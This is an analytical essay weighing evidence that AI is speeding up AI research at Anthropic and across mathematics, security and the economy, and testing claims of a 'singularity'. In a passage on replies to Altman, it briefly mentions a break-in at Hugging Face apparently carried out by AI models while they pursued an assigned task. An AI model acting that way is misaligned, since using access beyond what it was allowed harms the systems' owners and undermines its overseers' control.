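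The calculation also assumes that progress would have continued at the old rate without AI. If ideas were getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed to 80% of the old rate, and AI's effect would then be larger than the observed acceleration. METR reports, however, that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" there.

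### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version sets two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

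According to the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI had sped up research at the company considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that a true factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

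"Not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate as a central estimate, but it did not show how close and uncertain the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

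By early November, Anthropic's filing for its share sale said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The public numbers put total progress at about 1.9 times the old rate, with two inside the range of uncertainty. Cotra is probably right if the policy only requires AI to be a plausible main cause of the doubling, but if AI itself must account for all of it, the central figure of 1.7 is too low. The policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the first condition before the measured rate reaches two.

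### From a doubled rate to a forecast

Cotra's larger claim is that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by about ten times. She infers this from the doubled rate of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which hasn't accelerated, so software research must be going perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If software research depends equally on people and experiments, and the computers for experiments haven't sped up, the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the software figure at 2 to 3 and the labour figure at 4 to 9. She then raises the labour figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

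The logic is sound, but squaring makes the result very sensitive to the starting number. The table follows her steps up to the squaring, using Redwood Research's assumption that software research accounts for two-thirds of progress.

| Starting assumption | Progress due to AI | Software research | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI caused a full doubling | 2.0× | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 1.9 times the old rate, 80% due to AI | 1.7× | 2.1× | 4.3× |
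| 1.4 times the old rate, 80% due to AI | 1.3× | 1.5× | 2.2× |

The bottom row requires a labour speed-up only slightly larger than the one technical workers reported in METR's survey. The relative weight of labour and computing power matters just as much. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, doubling progress would require a labour speed-up of between 3.7 and 21.

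Cotra notes that her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is weak support, because her method could have produced a wide range of answers and staff estimates have been too high before. In April, staff said they were 4 times as productive, while Redwood Research guessed 1.55 times. If that guess was right and staff are now overstating by the same ratio, the current figure would be closer to 5 than 12.

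In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the 1.7-fold speed-up to calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario of very rapid progress. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

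They reached similar dates by several methods. If the recent trend in research judgement continues without accelerating further, the date falls in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated gives late 2027. Staff members' estimates of their own uplift give mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when they use only the runs that match the 1.7.

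The methods share evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one company, and several methods depend on METR's estimate or on staff reports. If those are too high, the dates based on them will be wrong in the same direction.

The group's own earlier forecast is another reason for caution. In August, even its most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4 percent. The model could have been wrong, or the measurement could be too high. If METR's result were five times as likely with a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one, a 4 percent chance would rise to about 17 percent. Someone who thinks METR's redacted evidence is strong would use a higher ratio, and a ratio of 50 would raise the chance to about 68 percent. Selecting only the model runs that reach 1.7 skips this calculation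 and treats the measurement as correct.

Small differences in the inputs also change the dates a lot. The group's August post includes a simple forecast of when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It assumes that coders start out working 2 times as fast and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. The speedup then reaches 20 times in May 2028, the forecast date. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in METR's follow-up trial, moves that date to about May 2029, and starting from 4, the figure in Anthropic's poll, moves it to about September 2027.

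Cotra goes further in the subtitle, writing that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends mostly on that condition. In the growth model, even a tenfold labour speed-up fades if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's contribution. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That makes a rapid slowdown less likely, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. The index also covers mostly tidy tasks with clear answers, whereas Anthropic says large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing research directions.

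The forecasters can reasonably reply that waiting for certainty would be a mistake, because a real acceleration would leave little time to respond. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly for this reason and that their modelling may contain errors. METR's assessment justifies preparing for what they forecast, but it doesn't make 2027 much more than one serious possibility, because so much depends on a single year at one company.

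### Data that would settle the dispute

The simplest improvement would be to have other people examine the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena it. Independent experts bound to secrecy could also publish their own estimates of the 80 percent figure without revealing the data. Readers would have much more reason to trust the figure if three teams separately arrived at 75, 80 and 85 percent than if they arrived at 20, 50 and 80 percent.

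Other AI companies should apply the same index to their own unreleased models, using questions that no developer has seen. This would show whether 1.9 or 1.4 is more accurate. It would also help to include tasks without clear answers, such as proposing a research programme that specialists judge a year later.

To measure software progress directly, a company could keep its training methods from each quarter and train a model with each set, using the same amount of computing power every time. If the quarterly improvement in late 2026 were twice as large as in 2024, research would have sped up. Training small models would keep the cost down, although some methods work well only in large ones.

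It is harder to establish whether AI caused a speedup, but companies could run trials without asking anyone to give up AI. When a new model is ready, they could give it to randomly chosen research teams and have the others use the previous model for two months. Managers who didn't know which team had which model would then judge the value of the results. This would measure how much each new model adds to research, which the feedback loop of AI improving AI depends on. Staff would also be more likely to accept using the previous model than having no AI at all.

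The next year of index scores will also help show what caused the faster progress. If it came from a single improvement in training methods, the rate will probably hold steady or fall back towards the old one. If AI is the main cause and its contribution is compounding, the rate should keep rising, perhaps to three times the old one, even if training compute grows no faster than before. The result would be much harder to explain away if forecasters recorded now which rate they expect.

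## Singularity: testing for acceleration across fields and the economy

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate covers only one company. A singularity would be a much bigger change, though how much bigger depends on what the speaker means by the term.

### Four meanings

In mathematics, a singularity of this kind occurs when a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies this meaning to AI. As in the growth model of AI research, capability reaches a singularity if the feedback is strong enough, which here means that capability grows at a rate proportional to its own level raised to a power, p, above 1.

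To estimate p, they suggest plotting the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability and taking the slope. But a capabilities index has no natural zero, and the slope depends on where zero is set. Suppose models' scores rise from 130 to 150 while the rate of improvement doubles. The slope is about 4.8, which points to a singularity. If we subtract 115 from every score, the scores rise from 15 to 35 and the slope is about 0.8, which doesn't point to one. Anbar Jafari and colleagues fix a zero so that everyone calculates the same slope, but an equally reasonable zero could give the opposite answer.

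An intelligence explosion in I. J. Good's sense doesn't need anything to become infinite, so the strength of the feedback loop is the main evidence for or against it.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put more weight on prediction. An article from the University of Sydney gives his 1993 definition as the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Forecasters could test the part about prediction. Someone who answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question has an average squared error of 0.25, and a useful forecaster does better. If good forecasters once beat 0.25 on questions five years ahead, but now do so only one year ahead on similar questions, the period they can usefully forecast has shortened. A single miss, such as the nine-year error on the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't show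 this, because forecasters also miss when change is slow.

Sam Altman has described something gentler, a transformation that arrives gradually while ordinary life carries on.

| Meaning | What would count against it | Whether people can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that becomes infinite | Progress that slows, or a feedback loop that stops getting shorter | Only partly; the outcome depends on levels nobody has reached |
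| Intelligence explosion | Acceleration that fades when staff and computers stop growing | Yes, with experiments inside AI companies |
| Horizon for prediction | Forecasts that stay as accurate as before | Yes for the next few years, no for the distant future |
| Gradual transformation | Nothing, unless the speaker names a rate and a date | No |

### What Altman meant

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects Altman's July remark with his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, with an unmistakable break. In Altman's version, people stay in control and each new ability soon becomes routine. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, this version is weak because any new ability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

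In the essay, quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman calls AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagines doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. A decade in a year would be a tenfold speed-up, far above METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

In December, Altman told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). In July he had said we were already in it, so he probably meant something different by the word in December. He was now talking about models so much smarter than people that it becomes hard to guess what they could do or how soon, which is closer to Vinge's horizon. He also said he wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and called for limits on it.

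Other leaders of AI companies use the word just as loosely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Elon Musk saying "We are in the Singularity" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying the world is in its "foothills". The article also notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers.

Many of the replies were about the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed days before Altman spoke. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had assigned and OpenAI could still shut them down. That is a good reason not to treat the break-in as evidence of a singularity, but it doesn't rule one out, because runaway growth could happen even if people chose every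 goal.

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes several more replies. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blames the break-in on badly configured security and says that people have used tools to make better tools since the flint age. But he accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI. Gary Marcus calls the claim "laughable", though he is using Good's meaning, in which machines surpass experts at everything, and Altman may have meant something else.

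The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that from anywhere on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. If something doubles every year, next year's increase equals the current total, whatever the year. People are therefore about equally likely to feel that they are at a threshold whether or not a singularity has begun. A change in the growth rate itself would be better evidence.

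### Whether separate advances add up

A run of AI discoveries can leave the overall rate of discovery unchanged. Suppose mathematicians normally solve 20 problems a year, and in 2026 AI solves 10. If the year's total is still 20, AI has replaced some human work without speeding up the field, whereas a total of 30 would mean the field has accelerated.

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for changes of this kind in a note titled *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They collected public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, counting any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, and checked for a change of slope around January 2026. A sharp bend is convenient to test for because smoothly stretching the scale can't create or remove it, whereas whether a smooth curve is accelerating can depend on the scale, as with chess ratings.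 AI agents gathered and analysed all the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

They found the clearest acceleration in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The table includes cURL, a program for transferring data over the internet, and OpenSSL, software for encrypting it.

| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Credited to AI in 2026 |
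|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

The increase at cURL includes more flaws rated above "low" severity, from two of nine in 2025 to 14 of 36 in the first half of 2026. But 11 of those 14 carried no AI credit. Some of the finders may have used AI without saying so, or the publicity about AI may have made everybody look harder.

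Attackers' use of these flaws has grown much less. The security firm VulnCheck recorded 45 percent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have exploited. The surge has continued. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, with the exploited share still near 1.4 percent.

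Old software also contains a limited number of flaws. If AI is clearing a backlog that built up over decades, the number of flaws it finds will eventually fall, even if AI keeps improving.

### Mathematics before and after the autumn

In August, METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated but found this hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint site arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts are a poor measure of discovery.

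The problems Paul Erdős left behind are a better source because there are so many of them. Solutions seem to have sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, when the number credited to AI jumped. The dates are uncertain, though. Cunningham and Rush took them from the years of the papers cited on the site that tracks the problems. The site's owner, Thomas Bloom, warns against using it as a record of when problems were solved. Cunningham and Rush also have no good explanation for the rise in 2024, so their method may well show other accelerations they can't explain.

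Ben Green's list of 100 open problems has firmer dates. Mathematicians resolved 13 entries from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the next eight months, people and AI systems resolved two more entries and half of another. Even if the half is counted as a full resolution, the earlier rate would produce three or more in about one of every eight such periods, so this is only weak evidence of acceleration.

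The autumn's results are much stronger evidence. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, so nobody could have selected them to make AI look good. In August, METR considered them too few to show a trend, since mathematicians had solved only one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September and the Riemann proof in November. If solutions arrived at random at the earlier rate of one in 26 years, the probability of two or more in a single year would be about 1 in 1,400. A rate estimated from one solution is unreliable, but even at three times that rate, the probability would be only about 1 in 160.

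Bauschard notes that in November Anthropic and OpenAI also posted proofs, five hours apart, of the same 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation. The two proofs count as one discovery, but they make it less likely that the autumn's successes came from one company's luck.

Mathematics is still a small part of science. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, sampled about 70,000 preprints and found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Authors who were already posting before 2020 appeared on more papers, but mostly because their teams had grown, and their output was flat when Brand divided the credit among co-authors. He also had AI agents review 4,800 proofs, expecting fewer mistakes now that authors could check their work with AI, but the error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before. Most of these data end in 2025,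 so they can't rule out a change that began in January 2026. They suggest that mathematicians were slow to use even the tools they had.

### Optimisation

If using AI to build better AI were already transforming technology, algorithms should be improving faster. METR examined seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency and found no clear change in the pace of improvement in any of them.

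In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time on fixed hardware. The time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or halved roughly every nine months. AI has received credit for five of the improvements, all fairly small. Progress has been steadier since September 2025 than in the eight months before, possibly because of undeclared AI help, but the competition is too irregular to tell.

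The data for the chess engine Stockfish are cleaner because an outside tester plays every new version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine. Stockfish gained about 675 rating points from 2013 to 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6 percent faster.

One of the seven records, the exponent for matrix multiplication, has changed since. It had fallen by only 0.0024 in six steps after 2010. OpenAI's October proof cut it from about 2.371 to 2.25, roughly 50 times as much as those six steps together. The exponent can't go below 2, so the proof removed about a third of the remaining distance. But this is a single jump in a theoretical limit, and it equals about six years of progress at the pace of 1969 to 1990, when people lowered the exponent by 0.43.

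Cunningham and Rush call the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle". In January, a research team used a simple method and little computing power to improve the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems it tried.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Differences in spending could explain much of the contrast between fields. Anthropic has offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, far more than anyone spends on the chess engine Stockfish. If spending on a search rises tenfold and discoveries rise fivefold, each discovery costs twice as much as before. The acceleration is real, but it will last only as long as the budget keeps growing. Recording discoveries per dollar would let researchers separate the effect of better AI from that of more spending.

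Secrecy could hide an acceleration, because an AI company has a strong incentive not to share a faster training method. Anthropic also limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with building advanced language models, which might slow outsiders in contests like nanoGPT. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for flat progress in the chess engine Stockfish, which is open source and whose developers have little reason to hide an improvement. Stockfish is therefore better evidence that AI doesn't yet speed up every kind of optimisation, though perhaps few people have tried using AI to improve chess engines.

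A change in reporting can look like acceleration. A company that starts publishing flaws it used to fix quietly will seem to have more of them.

Counts also give the same weight to trivial and great results. Brand cites research by Mert Demirer and colleagues in which AI increased programmers' lines of code more than tenfold but had far less effect on the number of software releases. Mathematicians could reduce the problem by choosing a few hundred open questions now, rating their importance, and recording when anyone answers one. Rating the questions in advance would be better than rating the answers afterwards, because a question may start to look easy once AI has solved it.

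### Nordhaus's economic tests

A singularity that changes the world should eventually appear in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus set out tests for a large upward break in economic growth. In his account, machines and software become so cheap and so good at replacing labour that they do most of the work. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises six of the tests.

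| Measure | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth was slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Rising by about half a point a year |
| Price of capital goods | Falls very fast | Falling fairly slowly, except for computers |
| Capital compared with output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information's share of capital | Rises until it dominates | Rising, but more than 100 years from dominating |
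| Wages | Growth speeds up | Growth was slowing |

Wages should rise even as capital takes a larger share of income, because workers' smaller share of a much larger total can still be more money.

The tests include shares because rapid progress in one sector does little for the whole economy if that sector stays small. Suppose productivity grows by 30 percent a year in information goods and 1 percent everywhere else. If information goods make up 10 percent of spending, average growth is 3.9 percent. If falling prices cut that share to 5 percent, the average drops to about 2.5 percent, even though the technology is improving just as fast. If the share rises to half, the average is 15.5 percent. A singularity therefore requires people and businesses to buy so much more of these goods that spending on them rises as their price falls.

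Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near and would come no earlier than about 2100. That date is less secure than his tests because dividing the remaining distance by half a point a year assumes that the share will keep rising at a constant pace. An accelerating process would also have started slowly. Participants in the forum discussion objected that he used a short run of data and a model with strong assumptions, though one of them still considered his evidence a reason to put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent.

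### The economy in 2026

Believers in a singularity can cite the latest US productivity figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. In nonfinancial corporations, output per hour was 5 percent higher than a year earlier.

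But quarterly figures swing widely. The bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6 percent, and Quartz (2026) reported growth of 0.3 percent for the first quarter. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity outside farming rose 2.4 percent, slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. This faster growth began before AI could do much useful work, and it only brings growth back to its long-run average.

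Total factor productivity is a better measure of technology because it leaves out growth that comes from using more labour and capital. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, FRED, shows it rising 1.6 percent in 2023, 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Its growth slowed while AI models were improving quickly, though the figures end in 2025.

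Capital's share of income has risen, as Nordhaus's test requires. Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The rest went to capital, broadly defined to include profits and rent. But Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising before modern AI, and even if labour's share fell by a percentage point a year, it would take about half a century to reach zero.

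The two remaining measures with recent figures don't suggest a singularity. After inflation, hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent over the year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital input grew 2.7 percent in 2025 and output grew 2.6 percent, so businesses were not yet using much more capital per unit of output.

Business surveys help explain why the economy has changed so little. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60 percent in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. A flat share could hide a growing effect, since a company whose gain rises from 1 percent of profit to 10 percent still counts once. But it does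 mean the benefits aren't spreading quickly to new companies.

Suppose the businesses using AI produce a quarter of US output. If AI had made them 10 percent more productive over the past year, national productivity would have grown about 2.5 percentage points faster than otherwise. Actual growth was 0.2 points above the long-run average, which would correspond to a gain of 0.8 percent at those businesses. Growth was 0.9 points above the average for the previous, weaker cycle, which would correspond to a gain of 3.6 percent. AI may not have caused either gain, but both are far too small for a singularity that has already reached the wider economy.

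### Whether economic data arrive too late

A believer can reply that the economy is the last place to look. Axios makes this argument: even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI companies could take far longer to change daily life, because businesses must reorganise their work, governments must build up expertise, and workers must learn when to trust systems that keep changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole. Someone who falls past the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, notices nothing unusual at the time, he says in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

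One year of ordinary economic growth is weak evidence against an explosion in growth having begun. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, enough to double output in under three years. If annual growth started at 2.2 percent in January 2026 and doubled every five years, it would pass 30 percent in about 19 years but average only about 2.4 percent in the first year. A figure of 2.4 percent for 2026 is therefore about equally likely whether or not such an explosion has started, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

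By the same ratio, the data support neither people who cite them as proof that nothing is happening nor people who believe the singularity has begun. If no figure published this year could count against that belief, none can count in its favour, including the 4.9 percent. Bostrom's comparison to an astronaut falling into a black hole doesn't answer this objection, because an astronaut who knows the black hole's mass can calculate where the horizon is without feeling anything. The equivalent for AI is measurement inside the companies, such as METR's work at Anthropic.

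A lag is a reasonable explanation if the person offering it says how long it will be. Believers could predict, for example, that US productivity growth will average more than 5 percent over some four-year period before 2035. They could also name the measures that should change first. Companies have to buy computers and software before these can raise output, so information's share of the capital stock should rise well before productivity does.

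Some believers make predictions that data can contradict. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes, predicted at least a million proved conjectures and solved problems by the end of 2026. OpenAI's unusually large October release contained several hundred results. He will almost certainly be wrong, but he specified what he expected and by when, which Altman did not do in either of his remarks about the singularity.
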